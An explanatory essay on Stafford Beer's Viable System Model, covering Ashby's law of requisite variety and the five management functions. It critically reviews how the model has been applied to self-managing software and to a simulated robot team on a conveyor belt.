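# Stafford Beer's Viable System Model as an architecture for autonomous and multi-agent systems

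## What is the Viable System Model, and how does it reconcile autonomy with cohesion?

The Viable System Model describes the functions that an organisation or organism must perform to survive in a changing environment. Stafford Beer (1926–2002), the British management theorist who developed it, worked in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals, machines and organisations. He called a system viable if it can keep a separate existence and identity, and held that every viable system, from a cell to a state, performs the same five functions. Consultants have used the model mostly to diagnose firms and public bodies. Since about 2000, engineers have also used it to design self-managing software and teams of robots.

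Beer began work on the model in the 1950s as a manager in the Sheffield steel industry, according to *Viable System Model*, a short introduction from Metaphorum, a group that develops his ideas. Few people followed his first version, which used set theory, and in *Brain of the Firm* (1972) he replaced the mathematics with the vocabulary of the nervous system. Some readers then took the model for an analogy between firms and brains, so he derived it again from first principles in *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979). His retrospective paper, Beer (1989), *The Viable System Model*, recounts this history and contains his most direct defence of the model.

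### Variety and Ashby's law

The model rests on a measure and a law, both from the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby. The measure is variety, the number of distinguishable states of a system. Ashby (1956) derived the law in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* from a game between a disturbance and a regulator. The disturbance picks a row of a table, then the regulator sees that choice and picks a column. The cell where they meet is the outcome, and the regulator tries to keep the number of different outcomes as small as possible. Ashby considered only tables in which no outcome appears twice in the same column, so no single response gives the same result for two disturbances.

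| Disturbance | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | d |
| 2 | b | e |
| 3 | c | f |
| 4 | d | a |
| 5 | e | b |
| 6 | f | c |

Here the regulator can respond to disturbances 1 to 3 with A and 4 to 6 with B, which leaves three outcomes, a, b and c. Three is the minimum because each outcome appears at most once in each column, so with two columns one outcome can cover at most two of the six disturbances. In general, *r* disturbances and *c* responses leave at least *r*/*c* outcomes, so lowering this minimum for the same disturbances requires more responses. On a logarithmic scale the division becomes a subtraction, which gives the Law of Requisite Variety: the variety of outcomes is at least the variety of disturbances minus the variety of responses.

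People often quote a stronger version, in which a controller must have at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. Heylighen and Joslyn reject that version in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*. Some disturbances die away without any response, an effect they call buffering, which reduces the variety the controller needs by the same amount. Their example is a bacterium that can only increase or decrease the rate of its random movements, yet finds food and avoids poison in a fairly complex environment. The law therefore applies only to disturbances that need different responses, and how many do is an empirical question for each system.

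A market always generates more variety than a firm can match, and a firm more than its managers can match. Beer concluded that each regulator has to reduce the variety that reaches it (attenuation), increase the variety of its own responses (amplification), or both. A monthly sales summary attenuates variety, while a map reference amplifies it, because a few digits pick out one place among millions. An order to cut all costs by ten per cent amplifies nothing, in Beer's view, since it contains no information about where to cut. He added that the channels between the parties also need enough variety, as does every point where a message is translated from one party's terms into another's. He liked to cite psychiatry, which had a vast number of names for mental illnesses but only a handful of treatments, so more names could not improve control of the illness.

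### The functions, and what fails without them

An online shop, for example, might run on three software services that share a database. One displays the catalogue, one takes orders, and one compiles sales reports.

The services are the shop's System 1, the operating units that do its work. Each has its own local management, a small controller that restarts the service after a crash and starts extra copies when traffic rises. In a 1994 class, also titled *The Viable System Model*, Beer told his students to count as System 1 only what the system is there to do. The shop isn't there to provide a database, so the database is not a fourth unit.

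Left alone, these units will get in one another's way. Suppose the report service starts a huge query at noon and slows the database. The order service's controller responds by starting more copies, and each copy opens new connections, which slow the database further even though every controller is working as designed. Beer had met the same problem as a young production controller in a steelworks, where one department wanted ten tonnes an hour and its supplier planned to deliver the whole lot on a Friday afternoon. System 2 is the coordination that damps such swings. His favourite example was the school timetable, which stops five hundred pupils from arriving at one room without any teacher resenting it as an order. For the shop, System 2 might be a rule that reports run at night and that a service waits longer after each failed connection. Without System 2, the units fight over resources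 and their activity can turn "deadly and self-defeating", according to a passage from a 1983 journal that Beer quoted with approval.

Beer excluded railway signals from System 2 because they are mandatory and therefore belong to the line of command. This distinction is harder to draw in software than it was in a steelworks, because a program follows a timetable and a command equally rigidly. The only differences are who set the rule and whether the units had any part in setting it.

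System 3 oversees all the units together, allocating resources and holding each unit to account for its current performance. During a sale, it might give the order service seventy of the database's hundred connections, leaving fewer for the catalogue. Beer said that System 3 could even close a profitable unit if the money would earn more elsewhere. Without System 3, the shop as a whole can do badly while each service runs at its own best setting, and nobody would be able to see the problem.

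System 3 relies on the units' reports, which may be wrong. The order service might report itself healthy while card payments fail. System 3* therefore occasionally checks the units directly, for example by making a test purchase and following it through to the database. In *The Viable System Model as a Framework for Understanding Organizations*, Espejo and Gill say these checks should be sporadic and infrequent, everyone should know that they happen, and they should reach only one level down. Most of their reasoning concerns trust between managers, which programs do not have. But the one-level rule also makes sense for machines, because a senior level cannot cope with the detail two levels below it.

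The systems described so far manage the shop's present internal operations, while System 4 monitors the outside world and prepares for the future. It forecasts holiday traffic, for example, and finds out that the database's supplier will stop issuing updates next year. Beer's most vivid description of a breakdown is of an organization without System 4, where System 5 collapses into System 3. He thought this likely because the people in System 5 have usually risen through System 3 and have few clear duties beyond being wise. When something goes wrong in operations, they become absorbed in a problem they understand and never return to their System 5 role. He compared the result to a cat without its higher brain, which kicks when prodded but doesn't plan.

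System 5 sets policy and identity, and settles conflicts between Systems 3 and 4. In the shop, System 3 would put every machine on today's orders, while System 4 would use a third of them to test a replacement database. System 5 decides between them based on what the shop is for. According to the same 1983 passage, if Systems 3, 4 and 5 do not exchange information constantly, System 3 develops tunnel vision and System 4 drifts into fantasy. If System 5 cannot represent the whole to the larger system around it, the whole may not survive. Systems 3, 4 and 5 together make up the metasystem, which manages the operating units as a whole.

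An algedonic signal, named from the Greek words for pain and pleasure, is an alarm or reward that bypasses the ordinary channels and goes straight to the top. The ordinary channels are designed to reduce the detail that reaches the top, so they can also filter out an emergency. If every payment fails for five minutes, for example, the alarm should not wait for the next routine report.

These functions do not have to be separate departments or modules. In *Diagnosing the System*, Beer (1985) wrote that his boxes are not those of an organisation chart, and that senior managers all take part in Systems 3, 4 and 5. A program could perform several of these functions, or share one with many other programs.

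The last element is recursion. Every viable system contains viable systems and lies inside another. The order service needs its own five functions, from the parts that do the work and something to coordinate them up to a policy about which orders to accept. The shop is itself an operating unit of the company that owns it. Beer extended the series down to molecules and up to the universe, and he accepted that one system belongs to many such series at once. Practitioners have to stop somewhere. Espejo and Gill stop at a small team responsible for a complete task, although they grant that a single person is also viable in theory. A software designer must also choose where to stop, because the theorem doesn't specify it.

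### The argument about autonomy

Beer's case for autonomy follows from Ashby's law. If each of the three services can get into 1,000 states that call for different treatment, together they have a billion combinations, and no central controller can hold a separate answer to each. It could instead hold 3,000 rules, one for each state of each service. But it would then amount to three local controllers in one place, and it would still have to receive every detail and send out every command before the situation changed. One of Beer's principles of organisation is that a channel must be able to carry more information in a given time than its source generates. A centre that tries to direct everything reaches this limit first, so the units must deal with most of their variety themselves. The early chapters of *Brain of the Firm* make the same case against organising things "down to the last iota".

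The strength of this argument depends on how much the centre can handle. A board of directors is severely limited, but a fast computer on a fast network may be much less so, and central control of three small services might work well. The argument is stronger when there are more units, their surroundings change faster, and messages take longer to arrive.

The case against complete independence is simpler. Units that pursue their own goals clash, as the noon query showed. A service that could ignore every shared rule, even the format of the shared data, would no longer be part of the shop. Beer told his 1994 class that autonomy is so hard to handle in practice because it is relative rather than absolute. Corfield (2023), in *Stafford Beer*, quotes his call for the maximum autonomy of the parts "short of threatening the integrity of the whole".

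The Law of Cohesion, in the second appendix of the 1989 paper, is Beer's attempt to make this exact. Under this law, the System 1 variety accessible to System 3 at one level of recursion equals the sum of the variety deployed by the metasystems at the level below. In other words, the centre deals with each unit through that unit's own management, and only with as much of the unit as its management presents. Suppose each of the shop's three services has a thousand internal states, but its controller offers the shop only four modes: normal, reduced, read-only and stopped. Each service then presents two bits of variety and the three together present six, so the shop's System 3 has 64 combinations to manage instead of a billion.

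The link constrains both sides, and Beer insisted that autonomy has a precise meaning and "does not mean zero interference". His example was the company takeover. The buyer always promises to respect the new subsidiary's independence, and often believes the promise. Beer called the promise poppycock, because connecting the subsidiary to the buyer's own systems inevitably absorbs some of its variety. A buyer who left all of that variety intact would risk a reverse takeover. In the same way, a fourth service that joined the shop would immediately lose the freedom to choose its own data format.

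Espejo and Gill observe that the stronger the lateral links between units, such as common standards, the less the management above needs to impose. Coordination through System 2 therefore achieves cohesion with the least loss of autonomy, and direct commands from System 3 are for exceptions.

As a design rule, the model reconciles autonomy with cohesion by leaving everything to the units except what the whole cannot survive without. It does not tell a designer how to identify those exceptions. The Law of Cohesion is an equation, but the appendix gives no procedure for measuring either side of it, and someone has to judge what threatens the integrity of the whole. If the metasystem makes that judgement and overestimates threats, it can justify almost any intervention in the model's own terms.

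### Are the five functions necessary and sufficient?

Beer claimed that the five functions are jointly necessary and sufficient for viability, which goes much further than calling them a useful checklist. He knew that many readers thought this claim rested on a biological metaphor.

Beer answered that the model is a formal mapping based on homomorphism, a simplification that merges many elements into one but preserves the relations between them. Ashby's example is reducing whole numbers to odd and even, which discards nearly all the information but keeps "odd times even is even" exactly true. Beer said he had simplified brains and firms in this way, found that the simplified versions matched one to one, and then tried the result on new systems. He conceded that nobody can prove such a model, but said that it can be falsified and that "the invariances held" as more people mapped more systems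 on to it. The mappings he listed range from steelmakers and bakeries to a honeybee colony.

This defence is weaker than it looks. Beer himself noted that any system can be mapped on to any other under some transformation, and he repeated Ashby's joke that the Rock of Gibraltar is a good model of the brain if one cares only about its extension in space and time. A long list of successful mappings is therefore poor evidence unless some of them could have failed, and it is unclear what would count as a failure. If someone found an organisation that survives without a System 4, Beer could have replied that it survives only at the margins of viability, which is what he said of universities and hospitals.

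Beer also conceded in the same paper that the boundaries of a viable system are arbitrary, and so is the number of functions. Another scheme of classification might not have produced five, and only closure by something like System 5 was unavoidable. He also accepted that observers impute a system's purpose to it, and that they disagree. When Beer was applying the model to Chile's economy in Project Cybersyn, President Salvador Allende told him that System 5, which Beer had taken to be the president, was the people. Given these concessions, "necessary" can describe only the jobs the functions do, not any particular division into five parts.

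*A Test of the Viable System Model* (Schwaninger and Scheef, 2016) tested the claim statistically, using 261 usable questionnaires from managers at an Austrian business congress. The managers rated how well developed each function was in their organisation. They also rated its culture on scales such as open to closed, and the study used these culture ratings as a proxy for viability. Stronger Systems 1, 2, 4 and 5 were associated with a healthier culture, but the coefficient for System 3 was slightly negative overall and clearly negative among small firms. The analysis could not statistically separate System 3* from System 3. Whether the functions were evenly developed made no difference, which fits poorly with the theory's requirement that Systems 3 and 4 balance.

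Schwaninger and Scheef conclude that their study strongly corroborates the model, and suggest that modern firms perform System 3 in ways the questionnaire missed. That may be true, but they offered this explanation only after the prediction had failed. The same person rated both the functions and the culture, so managers' general contentment could alone explain the correlation. The financial results they also examined were inconclusive. Every organisation in the sample still existed, whereas a test of necessity would also need organisations that no longer exist. Beer had proposed a team of organisational pathologists to examine these. Schwaninger and Scheef also report that they know of no published case in which an application of the model failed, but given the number of applications, this probably reflects what people choose to publish. The evidence supports using the model as a list of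 things worth checking, but does not settle the universal claim.

Beer wrote that the theory may deal not only with living things and groups of people but also with "such entirely inanimate systems as computer-based communication networks", and he thought cybernetics had been right to question the line between animate and inanimate. Some of the theory's difficulties are smaller for such systems. Critics had objected that people have free will and cannot be treated as components, but this objection does not apply to a database controller. Purpose is still something people attribute to a system, but a software designer can write it down before the system runs.

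## How has the model been built into self-managing software?

Software decays even though its code does not wear out, and *Viable Computing Systems* (Thompson, 2011), a doctoral thesis from Liverpool John Moores University, identifies two causes. The world changes around a program, as when a new law makes its tax calculation wrong. Maintenance also damages the program, because each repair adds code and often new errors, until programmers hesitate to touch it. Meir Lehman, who studied how large programs change over time, argued in 1980 that programs used in human activities cannot escape this decay because they become part of the world they model. For example, if an online shop shows customers which goods have almost sold out, people will buy differently, and the sales patterns that its stock software assumes will no longer hold.

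In March 2001 Paul Horn of IBM proposed that computer systems should manage themselves. He called the idea autonomic computing, after the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heartbeat and breathing without conscious effort. IBM listed eight abilities, of which the best known are that a system should configure, repair, optimise and protect itself. It should also keep detailed knowledge of its own components, take account of its surroundings, work with other systems through open standards, and anticipate what users will need while hiding its complexity from them. IBM left open how to achieve these abilities. Laws, Taleb-Bendiab and Wade, in *Genetically Modified Software*, called these requirements a "wish list" and proposed Beer's model as a guide to the missing architecture.

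### What the model adds to a control loop

The standard design for such systems is the MAPE-K loop. A controller monitors a component, analyses the readings, plans a change and executes it, using a shared store of knowledge at every step. In the previous section's online shop, the order service's controller could use this loop to measure response times, find that they exceed a limit, decide to add two copies of the service and start them.

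The knowledge often consists of rules, each prescribing an action to take when a certain event occurs and a certain condition holds. *A Specification Method for the Scalable Self-Governance of Complex Autonomic Systems* (Randles, 2007), another Liverpool thesis, describes how, as rules multiply, they conflict or one rule's action triggers another rule, possibly in an endless cascade. An engineer then has to take part of the system offline to correct them. Newer designs adjust the rules while the system runs, but in a very large system nobody can trace how an adjustment affects the whole.

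Beer's model seemed to supply what a single loop lacks, since a loop typically gets its goals from an administrator and reacts to its latest readings. In the model, System 5 sets policy inside the system, and System 4 looks for changes that have not reached operations yet. Because the model is recursive, a designer can also use one plan for a service, the shop and the company that owns it, instead of inventing a new kind of controller at each size.

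Nested loops could perform all the functions in Beer's model. An outer loop that works over months rather than seconds, and uses forecasts as well as response times, would be a System 4. A loop above it that can change the other loops' goals would be a System 5. A designer can build a valid stack of loops without forecasts or coordination between neighbours, but following Beer's model means accounting for each function. The model is therefore a good checklist for arranging loops, though it doesn't add to what they can do.

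Two groups were turning the model into software designs at about the time of Horn's proposal. One published *The Viable System Architecture* (Herring and Kaplan, 2001). Thompson mentions Charles Herring as a contemporary who applied Beer's model to autonomic computing, but does not describe his design. The other group, in Liverpool, produced a first design that is much better documented.

### The J-Reference Model

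Laws and colleagues published the J-Reference Model in 2001. It combines Beer's model with the Intelligent Resource-Bounded Machine Architecture (IRMA), which the philosopher Michael Bratman and two co-authors had published in 1988. IRMA is a design for a BDI agent, a program organised around explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. An intention is a partial plan that the agent has committed to, and it can leave some steps undecided until they are needed. For example, a traveller can decide to fly on Friday before working out how to get to the airport.

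Committing to plans reduces how much an agent has to deliberate. IRMA checks new options against the agent's current plans and drops any that conflict with them, so the agent deliberates only about the rest. An override lets a conflicting option through if it is important enough.

The J-Reference Model distributes this machinery over Beer's metasystem:

| Part of Beer's model | Boxes | What they do |
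|---|---|---|
| System 5 | World model, desires, deliberation process | Choose among the surviving options and issue intentions |
| System 4 | Environmental scan, opportunity analyser, filtering process | Detect outside changes, turn them into options and drop those that clash |
| System 3 | Planning process, plan library, reasoner, internal model, resource bargaining, scheduling | Turn intentions into plans, share out resources and track progress |

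Suppose the supplier of the shop's database announces that it will stop issuing updates. The environmental scan detects the announcement, and the opportunity analyser generates several options for moving to a new database. The filter drops any that would close the shop during the holiday sale, because the shop has already committed to the sale. Deliberation compares the remaining options with the world model and with the shop's desires, such as never losing an order, and makes one an intention.

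System 3 then looks for a plan in its library, and the reasoner works out any missing steps. Resource bargaining gives each service the resources it needs and holds it accountable for its share of the work. Scheduling produces an overall timetable, from which each service derives its own local one. Monitoring data flow back to the internal model, which records what the shop can currently do. Each service can contain the same arrangement on a smaller scale.

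Thompson's diagram of the design labels only Systems 3, 4 and 5. But the scheduling box serves as System 2, since Beer's favourite example of System 2 was a timetable.

Beer wrote that System 5 settles conflicts between Systems 3 and 4 but gave no procedure for doing so. IRMA provides the procedure a programmer needs. Randles points out that BDI agents had no provision for cooperation, and the Viable System Model's resource bargaining and shared schedules partly fill that gap.

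### What the Liverpool group built

The group tried out its ideas in an experimental in-vehicle information system for the emergency services, made of software agents. Thompson says the group reported success, but she gives no measurements. Two of her supervisors, Laws and Taleb-Bendiab, had designed the J-Reference Model, so her judgement of this work is not independent.

A later system helped clinicians choose treatment after breast cancer surgery. According to Thompson, it developed from a 2005 architecture by Randles and others that combined Beer's model with an extended BDI agent. Randles reports that he implemented only the part of its self-management that adjusts rules at run time. The more ambitious part, in which the system would reason about its own rules, was specified but not implemented.

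In the group's best-described experiment, a program received a stream of lists, each with five whole numbers, and had to put each list in order. It had a library of six standard sorting algorithms that ran at different speeds. The program tried them out, picked the most efficient and kept using it on the assumption that the next lists would be about as disordered as the last. The experimenters could make the disorder change smoothly or abruptly. Thompson reports that the program never selected three of the six: quicksort, merge sort and shaker sort.

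That is unsurprising, since quicksort and merge sort have their advantage on long lists. The possible gain was also tiny. Insertion sort needs four comparisons for five numbers that are already in order and ten if they are in reverse order. Every method needs at least four, so switching from insertion sort could save at most six comparisons per list. Trying the other five algorithms on a single list takes at least twenty comparisons, which is worthwhile only if many similar lists follow.

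Thompson presents the experiment as an application of Ashby's Law of Requisite Variety, with disordered lists as the disturbances and sorting algorithms as the responses. A list of five different numbers can arrive in 120 orders. But every algorithm sorts every list correctly, so one algorithm is enough to satisfy the law for all 120, and the others only improve the speed.

Thompson concedes that, more generally, a fixed library works only if a programmer has foreseen the circumstances and supplied a response to each. Laws and colleagues therefore turned to genetic algorithms, which vary and recombine candidate solutions, keep the ones that score best and repeat the process. They wanted a program that could extend its own library with sorting routines suited to the lists it was receiving. Thompson says their work demonstrated such tailored responses, but she gives no running times or comparison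 with an ordinary sorting routine.

### Thompson's set-theory version

Thompson wanted a formal grammar from which a designer could derive any viable computing system. In her notation, a subscript shows which of Beer's systems a symbol stands for and a superscript shows the level of recursion. Her main departure from Beer is a new System 0, consisting of an operation, its management and its environment. System 0 does nothing by itself. It becomes an operating unit only when it joins a System 2:

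S₁ = S₀ ∪ S₂

The sign ∪ means union, the set of everything that belongs to either side. An operating unit is therefore a managed operation plus the coordination that fits it in with others. This expresses Beer's point that uncoordinated units do not make a system.

Her full expression for System 1 adds the environments of these parts and a term for forecasting, which uses the environment that System 4 sees now (E₄ᵗ) and the one it will see next (E₄ᵗ⁺¹):

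(E₄ᵗ ∪ E₄ᵗ⁺¹) − (E₄ᵗ ∩ E₄ᵗ⁺¹)

The sign ∩ means intersection, or what the two sets have in common. Subtracting it leaves whatever is about to appear or disappear. If the shop has weekday traffic and card payments today, and will have holiday traffic and card payments next week, the result is weekday traffic and holiday traffic. Thompson describes this term as a forecasting capability, but it needs next week's environment as an input, and predicting that environment is the hard part of System 4's job.

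She applies the notation to the sorting program in two case studies. In the first, the environment is closed and supplies only the five-number lists. She treats the algorithms as System 2, which is odd because they do the program's actual work, a role Beer reserved for System 1.

The second case study has lists of eight numbers and an open environment, from which unforeseen disturbances can enter. It borrows a definition of successful regulation that Ashby had adapted from the biologist Gerd Sommerhoff. A disturbance *d* has two effects. It changes the environment to φ(*d*), and it prompts the system to respond with ρ(*d*). The two combine into an outcome ψ, and regulation succeeds if the outcome always falls within the set *G* of good outcomes:

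ψ(φ(*d*), ρ(*d*)) ∈ *G* for every disturbance *d*

In the sorting program, *d* is the degree of disorder, φ(*d*) is the list that arrives, and ρ(*d*) is the algorithm the program chooses. The formula specifies exactly what the program has to achieve, but a programmer would still have to find a suitable ρ. Thompson suggests that a genetic algorithm could do so without human help. She also says that random disturbances helped the system escape from mediocre solutions and reach better ones, as they do in some other search methods, but she reports no trials showing how often this happened.

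The thesis does not contain a working viable computing system. Its abstract describes a framework with "the future potential to be translated into code". One obstacle is that Thompson leaves the meaning of union for software to later research. Two sets of numbers have an obvious union, but two programs can be joined in many ways, and most of them will not work. Until someone defines union for programs, the grammar describes which parts a system should have but not how to connect them.

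### Where the translation strains

In Beer's organisations, people do the adapting. They notice things that matter even when nobody asked them to watch for them, and they can tell when a rule no longer serves its purpose. Thompson's reply is to copy what people do in each function and ignore their other characteristics. The designer's main task is then to decide what the system should sense. But a designer who decides this in advance has to foresee which changes will matter, which was the weakness of the fixed library.

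Randles calls a related difficulty the signal grounding problem. A system may detect that a number has crossed a threshold but have no account of what that means for the whole system. He proposes a separate observer system that works out the likely results of an action before taking it, using the situation calculus, a logic for describing how actions change a state of affairs.

Genetic algorithms save the designer from writing every response, but they need a score to select by. The score is easy to define for sorting, because the list must be in order and faster is better. For the shop, someone has to decide how many lost orders a cheaper database is worth. That is a policy decision, which belongs to System 5. Whoever writes the scoring rule makes that decision before the program runs, so the software needs less human judgement while it operates.

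The J-Reference Model's world model causes a different problem. Thompson says the BDI design brought with it a known difficulty from artificial intelligence, the need for a world model that stays complete in real time. No program can keep a full, current model of the shop's surroundings, which include its customers, competitors, suppliers and attackers. The Liverpool group answered with homomorphism, the kind of simplification Beer had used to defend his own theory. The group also cited Roger Conant and Ashby's theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Laws concluded that the ideal regulator would match its system in every detail, and that a simplified model must do when this is impossible.

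This is surely right as far as it goes, since every working controller uses a simplified model. But Lehman's argument about decay also applies to the simplification. Details that were safe to ignore at the start become important later, and a model that omits them will not show the change. Randles accepts that exhaustive monitoring is impossible and settles for likelihood instead of certainty. In one of his simulations, a selective monitoring strategy retrieved 67.3 per cent of the knowledge in a network where a few components had most of the connections.

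Beer held that every viable system contains viable systems. He could mostly rely on biology to satisfy this, but a program eventually comes down to instructions that cannot maintain or adapt anything. Thompson therefore ends the recursion at the bottom with elements that have no parts, and at the top by leaving out System 2, so that nothing can trigger a further level. The upper limit makes sense if System 2 exists to coordinate a unit with its neighbours, because the topmost unit has none.

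The lower limit is less satisfactory. Thompson sometimes describes the bottom level as a set of indivisible elements and sometimes as the empty set, but a union of empty sets is still empty. She also suggests that the computer's operating system could be the next level down, just as a firm relies on its employees' bodies to keep themselves alive. This is a sensible place for the boundary because an operating system manages its own resources, but the parts below it are still not viable. Software built on this plan can have as many recursive levels as are useful, but it cannot satisfy Beer's principle literally.

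Thompson made two more changes because machines are not people, and both go too far. She merged System 3* into System 3, reasoning that software can monitor constantly and so does not need occasional audits. But constant monitoring can still depend on the units' own reports, which System 3* exists to bypass, and a faulty service that wrongly reports itself as healthy will keep doing so however often it is checked.

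She also removed Beer's limit of seven operating units per level, which she attributes to the number of people who can work together effectively, and allowed infinitely many. Software can handle more than seven, but the number of possible conflicts grows much faster than the number of units. Seven units form 21 pairs, and a thousand form 499,500. There is therefore still a limit, which depends on how much the units interfere with one another.

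### Later research

Sterritt, who has worked on autonomic computing for more than twenty years, lists applications in robotics, cloud computing, swarms and cybersecurity, and describes the field's progress as mostly an engineering accomplishment. *Emergent software systems* (2018), a thesis from Lancaster University, reports that most approaches still relied on experts to write the models and policies that guided adaptation. *Losing control* (2016) had already argued for a more radical approach, in which software assembles itself from small modules and learns which combinations suit its current circumstances. A designer who takes this approach does not need to start with the Viable System Model's five functions.

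Beer's model kept a small following. Selin's master's thesis from Lisbon, *An Architecture for a Viable Information System*, applied it to the architecture of information systems. *A Design of the ViaBots Model for Industrial Assembly Line*, published in 2020, gives two other examples of technical uses, one in distributed automation and one in cybersecurity management. The most extensive work its authors knew of was a simulation, from their own field, of a conveyor belt run by a team of agents.

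## Does a team of robots work better when organised by the model?

The conveyor-belt simulation is the fullest test so far. The group at Riga Technical University that wrote the 2020 assembly-line paper built it to try out a design called ViaBots. The simulated robots kept the belt moving for more of the time with all the management functions working than with some or all of them disabled. The group did not compare ViaBots with any other method of organising robots, so the experiment cannot show that Beer's model works better than the alternatives.

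*ViaBots* (Romanovska, Lavendelis and colleagues, 2015) first proposed the design for autonomous sensor platforms. *Long-Term Adaptivity in Distributed Intelligent Systems* (Ardavs, Pudane, Lavendelis and colleagues, 2019) developed it and reported the simulation. The aim was to build robots that could cope with changes nobody had programmed for. One of the paper's examples is a robot that pushes feed on cattle farms along a fixed path. If it strays, a worker has to move it back by hand.

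### Roles and messages

ViaBots treats each of Beer's systems as a role, a group of tasks that any agent with the right abilities can take on. One robot can process parts and do System 3's calculations at the same time, and another can take over those calculations later. The designers sorted the functions in Beer's model into tasks for agents and messages between them. They left out functions that make sense only for people, such as creating a good working atmosphere. Beer's channels became three kinds of message:

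| Purpose of the channel | Where it runs | Message |
|---|---|---|
| Information and monitoring | Between the team and its surroundings, and up to the functions that oversee others | Plain message, or a broadcast to many agents |
| Command | From System 5 down to the robots | Message that the receiver must confirm |
| Coordination | Among System 2 units, and between Systems 3 and 4 | Negotiation, under rules that the designer has to write |

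ViaBots puts the local management of each operating unit in System 2, whereas Beer put it in System 1. It also has no separate role for System 3*. In the simulation, System 3 relies on totals that the System 2 units send it. In the appendix to *Diagnosing the System*, Beer warned that people were most likely to misread the model at Systems 2 and 3*.

These choices give some autonomy to the managers of the three lines of work but almost none to individual robots. Each operating unit in the simulation is a line of work that processes one type of part, and the units compete for robots. A robot must change its tools when its unit's management orders it to. The robots have speeds and batteries but not their own set of the five functions, so the simulation covers only one level of recursion.

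### One cycle of control

The belt carries parts of types A, B and C past the robots. Each part needs one robot, and each robot has tools for one type at a time. Changing tools takes about as long as processing three parts. If a part reaches the end of the belt and no robot can take it, the belt stops. The main measure of performance is idle time, the share of the run for which the belt stands still.

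In each cycle, every System 2 unit adds up the speeds of its robots, counts its waiting parts and reports both totals to System 3. System 4 predicts the coming mix of parts. System 3 then works out a control value for each type:

control value = (0.7 × predicted need + 0.3 × observed need) − available speed

A positive value means that the unit has too few robots, so it requests one from the other units. A unit that receives a request gives up its least productive robot only if its own control value would still be lower than the requesting unit's after the move.

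The following illustration uses invented figures for 15 equally fast robots, and measures speed in robots:

| | Type A | Type B | Type C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed share of parts | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Predicted share of parts | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Weighted share | 32% | 48% | 20% |
| Robots needed | 4.8 | 7.2 | 3 |
| Robots now | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Control value | −4.2 | +4.2 | 0 |

Suppose unit B takes its robots from A, which has too many. After four moves, A has five robots and a control value of −0.2, while B has seven and a value of +0.2. B is still slightly short, so it requests another. A fifth move would leave A at +0.8 and B at −0.8, so A rejects the request and the split settles at 5/7/3.

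Under the same rule, C could have given B a robot at the start, since C would then have been short by one robot and B by 3.2. C would have needed a replacement from A, adding a second tool change. Ardavs and colleagues give no rule for choosing between two eligible donors.

The simulation replaces the argument between Systems 3 and 4 with a weighted average whose weights are fixed. The researchers chose those weights, a decision Beer had assigned to System 5.

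### The conveyor experiment

The main experiment used 15 robots in three groups of five. Each robot could complete 9 per cent of a part per iteration, or step of the simulation, for two of the three types, but only 3 per cent for the third. Each group was slow at a different type. The run had four periods with different mixes of parts, like seasons. Ardavs and colleagues compared the full design with three reduced versions:

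| What they disabled | How the team carried on | Result compared with the full design |
|---|---|---|
| System 4's updates | Used an old forecast together with current observations | Performance fell 14% |
| System 3's updates | Kept its first allocation, which took account of the robots' abilities | Performance fell 40% |
| All management | Kept a first allocation that ignored the robots' abilities | Idle time rose 90% |

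They charted the idle time of every version, so the first two figures are probably also increases in idle time. A large percentage rise in idle time can mean a much smaller loss of running time. If the belt had stood still for 10 per cent of the run, a 90 per cent rise would bring that to 19 per cent and cut the belt's running time by about a tenth.

The team without System 3 and the team with no management both kept a fixed allocation based on the first period's mix of parts. They differed only in whether that allocation took account of what each robot did well. So if all the figures measure idle time, more than half of the 90 per cent came from matching robots to parts once, which an engineer could do before starting the belt. An allocation that ignores ability puts about a third of the robots on their slow task and reduces the average speed from 9 to 7 per cent. Any sensible fixed line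 would avoid that, so the 40 per cent is a better estimate of what continuous management added.

The 14 per cent figure probably exaggerates the value of forecasting. System 3 still gave the old forecast a weight of 0.7, so the team was following bad forecasts rather than working without any. Setting that weight to zero would have been a fairer test. The full design, by contrast, had perfect forecasts, because System 4 used the same figures that the simulator used to generate the parts. Chance may also explain some of the difference. In an earlier trial with 12 identical robots, runs with the same settings differed by up to 10 per cent. The researchers averaged four runs to reduce this noise, but 14 per cent is not far above it, whereas chance is a much less likely explanation for the two larger effects.

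The researchers found the weight of 0.7 by trial, again with perfect forecasts. Idle time was lowest with weights between 0.6 and 0.8. With a heavier weight, the team ignored the parts currently on the belt, which even a perfect forecast of the average mix does not show. A real forecast would contain errors and should probably get less weight. The tuning also used the same four periods as the main experiment, so it is unclear how well the weight would suit another pattern.

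Two other choices favoured the design. The researchers chose 15 robots because, at that size, how each robot was used still made a visible difference. This was reasonable for detecting an effect, but a team with robots to spare would gain less from good management. The robots' abilities also suited the trading rule. Any robot that was slow at its current type was fast at both of the others, so the least productive robot was always a good one to give away. If one robot were slow at everything, the units could keep passing it around, with a tool change each time.

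Ardavs and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one setup, only in simulation, and that different robots, arrival rates or forecasts could change the results. Their method of rating robots works only if each robot has tools for one task at a time. A human user played System 5 by choosing the robots, and the robot team could not change its own goal. The researchers think this suits a factory but may not be enough for missions that need longer autonomy.

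They nonetheless conclude that the experiment proves the functions of Systems 2 to 4 are "adequately defined". The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that this team did better when it used current information, forecasts and knowledge of its robots' abilities. A controller with a quite different structure might have used the same information equally well.

### Bidding as a rival method

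One such alternative is the contract net, a bidding method that Reid G. Smith introduced in 1980. According to Wikipedia's *Contract Net Protocol*, one agent acts as manager and announces a task, other agents send proposals, and the manager chooses among them. Any agent can be a manager or a contractor.

On the conveyor, each robot could bid the time it would need to finish a part. At 9 per cent per iteration, a part takes about 11 iterations and a tool change about 33. For a type B part, an idle robot with the wrong tools would bid 44. A robot with the right tools and 5 iterations left on its current part would bid 16 and win.

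Ardavs and colleagues mention the contract net only in their introduction, where they say that it can allocate an isolated task to the best performer, but that a team also needs ways to allocate many tasks and to notice when to reallocate them. This example supports their point, because the idle robot would change its tools only after a queue had built up, even if a forecast showed that many type B parts were coming.

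However, some bidding methods handle several tasks together. In the Consensus-Based Bundle Algorithm, each robot picks a bundle of tasks, and the robots then exchange messages to resolve conflicting claims. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) calls it a widely adopted baseline. A basic comparison would also have needed little new software, because the simulation ran on JADE, a multi-agent platform with a ready-made bidding component, *ContractNetInitiator*.

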